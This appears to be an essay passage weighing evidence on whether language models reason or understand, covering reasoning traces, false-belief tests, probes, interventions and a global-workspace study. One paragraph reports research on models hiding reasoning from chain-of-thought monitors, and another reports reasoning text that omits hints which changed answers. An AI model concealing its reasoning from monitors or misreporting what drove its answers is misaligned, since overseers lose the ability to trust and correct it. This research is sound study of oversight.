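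Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has pressed this criticism hardest. One of their papers has the title *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), and they tested the idea in *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025). They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. For the intermediate text, they used the steps of a standard search method called A*, which always explores the square with the lowest value of

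f = g + h

where *g* is the number of steps taken to reach the square and *h* is an estimate of the number still to go. A square that took 4 steps to reach and is about 6 from the goal scores 10, so A* explores it before one that scores 12. Because the method is exact, the researchers could check every line of a model's "thinking", which is impossible with a rambling passage of English.

Researchers trained three models to solve mazes. The first learned from mazes and correct paths only. The second also learned from the steps the A* search algorithm took to solve each maze. The third was given the A* steps for a different maze, followed by the correct path for its own. On new mazes of the same type, the first model found a valid path about 5 percent of the time, the second about 50 percent and the third about 52 percent. On mazes made by a very different method, the second succeeded about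 2.5 percent of the time and the third about 26 percent. Even the model trained on correct steps sometimes reached a right path after steps that broke the rules of A*.

Intermediate text helped a great deal, even when it was about the wrong maze. The third model did better than the first, which shouldn't have happened if a model could benefit only from text that described a proper search. This is strong evidence that we shouldn't infer from improved answers that the text records a process of reasoning.

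It is weaker evidence about the second model, which might have used its correct steps even though the third did not need correct steps. To find out, we could change one of the second model's steps partway through and see whether its answer changes. The models were also small and trained only on mazes, whereas commercial models have learned from text in which the words usually do bear on the conclusion.

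In a related study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Siddhant Bhambri and colleagues in the same group trained models to answer questions using four types of intermediate text. The models did best with the long passages produced by DeepSeek's R1. A hundred people rated those passages the hardest to follow of the four types, so text that helps a model may explain the answer poorly to a person.

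In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers found that models' intermediate text often left out a hint that had changed their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and picked out the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its intermediate text only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. The rest of the time, the text gave some other route to the answer.

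Other results from 2025 point the opposite way. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Dacheng Li and colleagues trained a much larger model on long worked solutions. Training on solutions that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percent compared with training on correct ones, which fits what Kambhampati's group found. But accuracy fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the steps or deleted some. The order of the steps evidently mattered, and it would not if the text only gave the model more time to calculate.

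Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered an explanation for the conflict in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguished intermediate text that rationalises an answer from text the model needs to compute it. A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. When the researchers made the tasks hard enough to need several steps, the models had to write the steps down, where a monitor could see them. Models could learn to hide what they were doing, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

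Developers therefore use the word "thinking" for text that serves different functions on different tasks. The shared name doesn't show that all of this text works the same way, so a critic who finds one case where the text's meaning has no effect on the model's answer can't conclude that it never does.

### Metaphors as a source of hypotheses

Mental words can still be useful in research. The philosopher Richard Boyd defended scientific metaphors in *Metaphor and Theory Change* (1979). Some metaphors, such as the comparison of an atom to a tiny solar system, only help to teach a theory that scientists can already state literally. Scientists use others, which Boyd called *theory-constitutive*, to make claims they cannot yet adequately paraphrase in literal terms. His examples came from psychologists who described thought as information processing and the brain as a kind of computer. He argued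 that such a metaphor can pick out a real phenomenon before anyone can define it, and that it prompts other researchers to work out in what respects the likeness holds.

AI researchers have often based programs on ideas about human thought. Much early work relied on tidied-up versions of things people do consciously, such as following rules, drawing inferences and planning. If those researchers had allowed themselves only meaningless names like G0034, they might never have thought of the programs.

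Boyd's defence is convincing as an account of where hypotheses come from. Suppose a researcher is used to saying that a model "plans" its poems. The word leads her to guess that the model picks a rhyme before it starts a line, rather than looking for one when it reaches the end. She can test this by examining the model's internal activity at the start of the line. Anthropic's researchers did so in 2025, in work that Keller and Eisenmann describe, and found that the model had already identified candidate rhymes. That finding supports her hypothesis, but it would support it equally if she had got the idea some other way.

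When a metaphor repeatedly leads to successful predictions, that counts in its favor, but only if we count the failures too. Suppose researchers use the idea of "planning" to generate twenty hypotheses, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing its test by luck. We should expect about one to pass even if the model does no planning. If the researchers report only that one, the metaphor will look much more successful than it was.

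Keller and Eisenmann defend the possibility of machine cognition against people who think that any mental description of a language model must be misguided. They mention a 2023 editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* that recommended editing such language out of papers. In their view, strong opposition to such language often rests on two mistakes, one of which is to suppose that a simple training objective can produce only simple processing. *Deflating Deflationism* also disputes this assumption. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, which rewards only survival and reproduction, yet has led animals to defend territories and form social bonds.

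The other mistake is to treat mental abilities as all or nothing. In one test of whether a model can track beliefs, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that she would believe it held chocolate. Ullman concluded that such models probably have no grasp of other minds. But Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many of these errors disappeared when they explained what a person can see through a transparent bag. The model may have lacked information about transparent bags, and Keller and Eisenmann think it is wrong to infer from such failures that a model lacks an ability altogether.

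Both arguments succeed against a blanket refusal to consider mental descriptions, but neither is evidence that a particular description is true. The second can also make a claim about an ability untestable, because if every failure shows only that a model has the ability to a lesser degree or in a different form, no failure could count against the claim. Whoever makes the claim should say in advance which results would count against it.

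The defenders sometimes make mistakes too. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe, like those Keeling and Street discussed, that told true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy, and conclude that the model itself "is determining the truth of a statement". The probe's success shows that information about truth is available in the model's internal activity, but showing that the model uses it would take a further experiment. A reader would notice this gap in the evidence at once if "G0034" replaced "determining".

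Researchers can use mental words if they also say what the program does. When Winograd (1973) introduced his program for conversing in a limited domain, he wrote that it "understands" language, in quotation marks, and explained in the same sentence that it did so using a model of the subject under discussion and of the context of the conversation. Readers could tell from this description what to test, even without the word "understands".

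## Tests on the machines themselves

Winograd's readers could check his description by typing sentences that the program should handle if he was right. Such a test differs from an ascription because someone predicts what the machine will do if it has an ability, and the prediction can fail. To be strong evidence, the test must also rule out other ways of getting the right answers, as psychologists learned from the horse Clever Hans.

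### Clever Hans

In 1904 crowds in Berlin came to see Hans, a horse whose owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him arithmetic. When someone asked Hans for the sum of two numbers, he usually tapped out the right answer with his hoof. A commission of thirteen people, including a vet, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, looked for a trick and found none.

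The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one experiment, von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans was right about nine times in ten when the questioner knew the answer, and no more than about one time in ten otherwise. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then straightened up without noticing when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when they straightened up.

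Hans would be expected to answer correctly in front of a crowd whether he could add or was reading cues, so years of correct answers had a likelihood ratio of 1 and favored neither explanation. The two explanations made different predictions for trials in which nobody present knew the sum. Suppose that in those trials a horse that could add would still be right 90 times in 100, and a horse that relied on cues only 10 times. Each wrong answer then has a likelihood ratio of 10/90, or about 0.11, for the hypothesis that Hans could add. Two wrong answers bring the ratio down to about 0.012.

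Hans had learned to read movements that thirteen observers missed, so the experiment didn't show that he was stupid, only that he lacked the ability von Osten thought he had.

### Where Sean will look for his book

The Sally-Anne task, in which a marble is moved, is a version of the *false-belief task*, which psychologists have used since 1983. A child can't pass it by saying where the marble really is. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, gave a written version to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. In one of their stories, Sean puts his book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, either while Sean watches or while he is in the kitchen. The story ends "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the researchers checked whether GPT-3 gave a higher probability to "box" or "basket".

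The researchers wrote new stories so that GPT-3 couldn't have read the answers in training, and they registered their main analyses in advance. They made 16 versions of each of 12 stories, varying which location was mentioned first and which last. A program that always chose the first location mentioned, the last one, or the object's real location would be right only half the time.

GPT-3 was right 74.5 percent of the time and people 82.7 percent. The smallest models did no better than chance. Whether Sean had seen the move affected people's answers in a way that GPT-3's probabilities could not account for.

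The gap between GPT-3 and people is less certain than the gap between GPT-3 and chance. The human score excludes the many participants who failed simple questions about where the book was. Among all participants who named one of the two locations, only 73.1 percent were right, slightly below GPT-3's score. But GPT-3's answers depended partly on the wording. It leaned towards the original location when the story ended "Sean thinks the book is in the", perhaps because people tend to write "thinks" about someone who is mistaken.

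In 2023, Ullman changed details in familiar stories, for example by making a bag of popcorn transparent, to test whether GPT-3.5 was following the story or only its usual outline. Some of its mistakes may have come from not knowing what people can see through a transparent bag, but this is less likely to explain others. In one version, the person can't read the label on the bag, so it can't mislead her. In another, Mark moves a cat while John is out. Asked where Mark will look for the cat, GPT-3.5 chose the place Mark had taken it from.

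Later tests had more controls. In a study that Keller and Eisenmann describe, Michal Kosinski (2024) had an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write 40 new tasks. He counted a task as solved only if the model answered all 16 questions correctly, including questions about versions in which nobody was mistaken. A model that guessed between two locations would do this only about once in 65,000 tries. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. Keller and Eisenmann also report that large models passed a harder task, about what one character believes another believes, but did not always pass when researchers reworded it.

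By 2026 the original task is a poor test of a leading model because GPT-4 had already matched people on it and because it is so famous. Ullman's alterations have also been public for three years, so a model that now answers the transparent-bag version correctly may have learned about it from discussions of his paper. Researchers can write new alterations, but they disagree about what a success would show. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) that much of the disagreement arises because researchers don't say whether a model should match people's answers or the way people arrive at them.

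### Defining a rhyme scheme and using it

Exams work on people partly because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If a student can explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, a teacher can reasonably expect her to recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue that an exam question written for people is a fair test of a model only if models misunderstand things the way people do. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have put up to impress Catherine the Great.

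Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined them correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether something was an example of the concept, to produce an example, or to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

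Their measure of failure, the *potemkin rate*, was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The first figure is easy to misread. Someone who guesses whether an example fits will be right half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean no better than guessing:

potemkin rate for recognising examples = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models were right about 72.5 percent of the time. A teacher who had read their definitions would expect a much higher score, but 72.5 percent is well above chance, so "the models don't understand the concept" is too strong a reading.

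The argument also needs a comparison with people. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing something only because of what you have already spent on it, and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. If people who defined these concepts correctly also made errors a quarter of the time, the models' errors would not distinguish them from people.

A second experiment is less open to this objection because it compares each model only with itself, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model's idea of a concept is the same as ours. The researchers had a model produce an example of a concept and then asked it separately whether the example fit the concept. Models sometimes rejected their own examples, at rates that varied widely between models. People contradict themselves too, but a model that often does so can't be applying one stable idea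 of the concept in both tasks.

The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the method still works, because a researcher can choose concepts that a new model defines well and test whether it can use them.

### Reading a network and changing it

Two machines can give the same answers for different reasons, so researchers also look inside them. They have an advantage over neuroscientists here. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, a brain scan typically averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, but a researcher can read the exact activity of every artificial neuron in a network.

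A probe, such as the classifier that separated true statements from false ones, can show that information is present in a network's internal activity, or *activations*, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers use an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. McCarthy's candle under the thermostat was an intervention. Anyone can see that the thermostat's reading follows the room's temperature, but we learn that the reading controls the furnace when the candle raises the reading and the furnace goes off.

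Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on a network that predicted moves in the board game Othello. Players place discs to trap lines of their opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a disc may change colour several times in a game. The researchers trained the network on millions of games written as lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After training, it chose a legal move 99.99 percent of the time.

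It might have done this by memorising sequences, so the researchers trained another network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The new network still made almost no illegal moves in games that began that way. Memorising sequences couldn't explain this result on its own, though a large collection of rules of thumb might.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for probes trained on the activations of an untrained network. This control matters because a powerful probe might compute the board from any trace of the moves, even if the network had not. The comparison shows that most of the probes' success came from what the network had learned.

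For the intervention, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from black to white. If the network used this information, it should then have predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Judged by that board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 afterwards. The method worked just as well for boards that could never occur in a real game, so the network couldn't have been recalling a similar position.

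These results strongly support the claim that the network tracks the board and uses that information to choose moves. But the probes had to be fairly complicated, because simple ones did badly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes worked well if they tested whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black. The researchers had first used categories that were natural for a spectator but not for this network. A probe can therefore fail because the information is missing or because the researcher looked for it using the wrong categories.

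### Orbits without gravity

A network may predict something well without finding the principle that explains it. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example an earlier study that trained a network on taxi routes. The network predicted routes well, but the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a principle that physicists have known since 1687. They trained a network on the movements of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict a planet's next position very accurately. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies depends on their masses, *m₁* and *m₂*, and the distance between them, *r*:

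F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force on a planet twice as far from its star would be a quarter as strong. A network that had found this law while learning to predict positions should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces too. The researchers trained the network further on forces, then used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its answers. The formula was nothing like Newton's and changed with the solar systems they used. They concluded that the network relied on rules of thumb that worked for the task it had learned but did not carry over to others.

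Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks this way. On new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards as alike if both allowed the same legal moves. This is consistent with what Li and colleagues found, since a network can contain information about every square and still rely mostly on the part that its training rewarded.

The network failed to find Newton's law, but it may still understand something about orbits. Johannes Kepler described how planets move decades before Newton explained why. One of Kepler's laws implies that a planet four times as far from the sun as the earth is takes eight years to go round it, and an astronomer can use that law without any idea of gravity. The network's failure counts against the claim that it understands gravity, but much less against the claim that it understands how planets move. Its predictions of position alone don't establish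 the second claim, however.

### A workspace inside a language model

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) starts from a metaphor. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has a *global workspace*. On this theory, specialised processes for vision, movement and language mostly work separately, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that they can all read from. The paper gives the example of someone reading, who doesn't notice her brain adjusting her posture but can describe an image that comes into her head.

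Saying that a language model has a workspace is no more evidence that it has one than naming a procedure UNDERSTAND is evidence that it understands. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) therefore listed what global workspace theory says about consciously accessible information in people and checked whether some of the information inside Anthropic's Claude models behaved the same way.

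First they had to find information that a model could report. At each layer of processing, a model holds a long list of numbers for each word fragment, which the later layers read and revise. The researchers' tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change in that list would affect what the model says:

J = average of (change in the final layer's numbers / change in this layer's numbers)

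They averaged over a thousand texts to find patterns that generally make a model likely to output a word, rather than patterns that do so only in one context. For any moment in the model's processing, the lens then gives a ranked list of words the model is ready to output, though it may not output any of them.

| In people, accessible information | What the researchers did | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
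| can be put into words | replaced "soccer" with "rugby" inside a model that was thinking of a sport | said it had thought of rugby |
| can be held in mind on request | told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting | copied the sentence while "orange" topped the list |
| is available for many purposes | replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it processed a Spanish passage | named the language as French, and gave "Bonjour" for hello and "Franc" for the old currency |
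| is not needed for routine work | made the same replacement | went on writing in Spanish |

The first row is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers built the lens to find what a model can put into words. The other results could easily have been different. For example, a model might have had one representation of Spanish for naming the language and another for recalling the currency, in which case changing one would not have affected the other.

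The researchers also checked whether any representation of a concept would do as well. They split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens picks out, which accounted for 6 or 7 percent of its variance, and the rest. When they used the lens's part to replace one item with another, the new item reached the model's five most probable answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they used the rest, scaled to the same strength.

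This experiment is more informative about understanding than a probe that only finds "Spanish" somewhere in the network. It is also relevant to Sloman and Croucher's requirement that symbols have a function in a larger system, because a single representation affected several quite different answers. That representation didn't interact with perceptions or motives, so it doesn't fully meet their requirement, but researchers can use experiments like this to test part of it.

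Anthropic studied its own models and invited outsiders to comment. One of them, Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model whose internals are public. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the theory that inspired the study, suggested further tests in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), some of them drawn from research on people. In one, the model reads a passage that suggests France without naming it, and is told to name either France or a different country. Removing "France" from the early layers of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name France when told to, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. This fits the theory's claim that the workspace helps suppress automatic responses.

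The likeness to the brain is only partial. Dehaene and Naccache point out that loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each word fragment. In people, information also enters the workspace either all at once or not at all. Later analyses found something similar when a model had to interpret ambiguous material, but the commentators don't think the study has fully demonstrated it. The lens is also limited to concepts that a single word fragment can express, so it may miss some reportable information.

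The findings also don't settle what it means for a model to have a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models experience anything. Dehaene and Naccache hold that, on their theory, being conscious of something is just having it in the workspace, but they urge caution about comparisons with people. In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has found in language models. They remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences, however, and have some doubts about the workspace itself.

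### Whether any test could settle the matter

On Searle's view, none of these tests could show that a machine understands. Good answers aren't enough, because the man in the Chinese room gives them too. Finding the right structure inside a machine isn't enough either. Suppose someone found the symbol in the room's papers that records what John ate, and changed it from lobster to chicken. The intervention would work, because the man would now hand back the symbol for chicken, but he still wouldn't know that the story is about food.

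Trott and colleagues cite Searle as an example of *axiomatic rejection*, the position that we should deny in advance, because of what language models are, that they have certain abilities. Someone who starts from odds of zero will never change her mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. If GPT-3 passes the false-belief task, she has to conclude that the task is flawed. The label doesn't quite fit Searle, who gave an argument for his conclusion and would have accepted a test for the brain's causal powers, though nobody can yet run one.

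The opposite position is the *duck test*, the principle that something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. Its defenders can say that many researchers accept success on false-belief tasks as evidence that infants and apes recognise what others believe, and that it would be unfair to demand more of a machine. This is a good argument against changing the standard merely because the subject is a machine. It is weaker if there is a specific reason to expect machines to succeed in some other way, as Pfungst had with the horse, and their training on human text is such a reason.

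Ullman takes a position between the two, that a test can be valid for people and not for language models. On this view it matters whether people and models solve the task by similar means, and probes and interventions can help find out. Trott and colleagues don't endorse any of these positions, and say their results can't decide between them. They favour testing the same ability with very different cues, a strategy from research on animals. For example, a chimpanzee might behave as though a rival can't see some food when the rival's eyes are closed, when his head is turned and when a screen is in the way. If it does so in all three situations, it is more likely to have grasped what they have in common. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) also discusses the question about AI alongside older ones about animals and infants.

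More varied tests narrow down what a machine can do, but people may still disagree about whether that is understanding. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance:

d = 0.5 × g × t²

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and *t* is the time in seconds. In one test, LOOK-UP is right 83 percent of the time and EQUATION 76 percent, because the formula ignores air resistance. LOOK-UP understands falling objects better if understanding means doing well on the test, but EQUATION does if it means having the right structure inside. The two scientists in the example disagree about which one understands better, though neither disputes any of the results.

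Chen and colleagues call these *ability-based* and *model-based* accounts of understanding. The ability-based account need not favour LOOK-UP, because it can require a program to handle new cases. If LOOK-UP stores only the distances for two and three seconds, it has no answer for two and a half, while EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres. On an ability-based account, a program's understanding consists of what it can do, though no test covers all of that, whereas on a model-based account a good score is at best a sign of something inside the program.

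Either account can include further requirements. One is that the machine must have acquired its model or ability through the right connection with the thing it understands. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex from their conversations. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that talking to her would have left it in exactly the same state. Someone who says that the therapist understands only the first Alex is appealing to its history. The other requirement is experience, as when a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, who can use the word "love" perfectly well, that she doesn't yet know what love is.

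What the network that predicts orbits can be said to understand depends on what understanding requires. On an ability-based account, it understands where planets will go next, at least in the solar systems it was tested on, but not gravity. On a model-based account, it doesn't understand gravity either, and whether it understands orbits depends on what its internal rules of thumb represent. The case for saying it understands planets is weaker still if that requires a causal connection with them, because it learned from simulations, though their programmers relied on astronomers' observations.

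Some philosophers propose definitions that today's networks can meet. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) says that an agent understands a property of a system if the agent contains an adequate internal model that follows real regularities, has a stable connection to the system and supports reliable prediction. He argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but usually fall short of scientific understanding, partly because their models do little to unify different phenomena. The distinction applies to the orbit network, which had nothing like the single law that covers both planets and falling apples.

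Lin (2026) says in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that current models have substantial *functional understanding*, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not the human kind, which depends on a body and experience. Tests can support the claim about functional understanding and show where it stops being true. The claim that models lack human understanding rests on an account of human understanding that a critic could reject without disputing any test result.

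It also matters which system is being tested. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with their usual resources, while doctors who could also consult GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher. The trial supports the claim that GPT-4 understands diagnosis much better than it supports the claim that a doctor with GPT-4 understands diagnosis better, which is about a different system.

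Chen and colleagues ask whether a regulator should allow an AI psychiatrist to prescribe drugs for anxiety. Two members of the regulator's panel could agree about every test of the system and still disagree about whether it understands anxiety, because one thinks understanding anxiety requires having felt it. Further tests wouldn't resolve that disagreement, but both members could learn from them how often the system prescribes the wrong drug.
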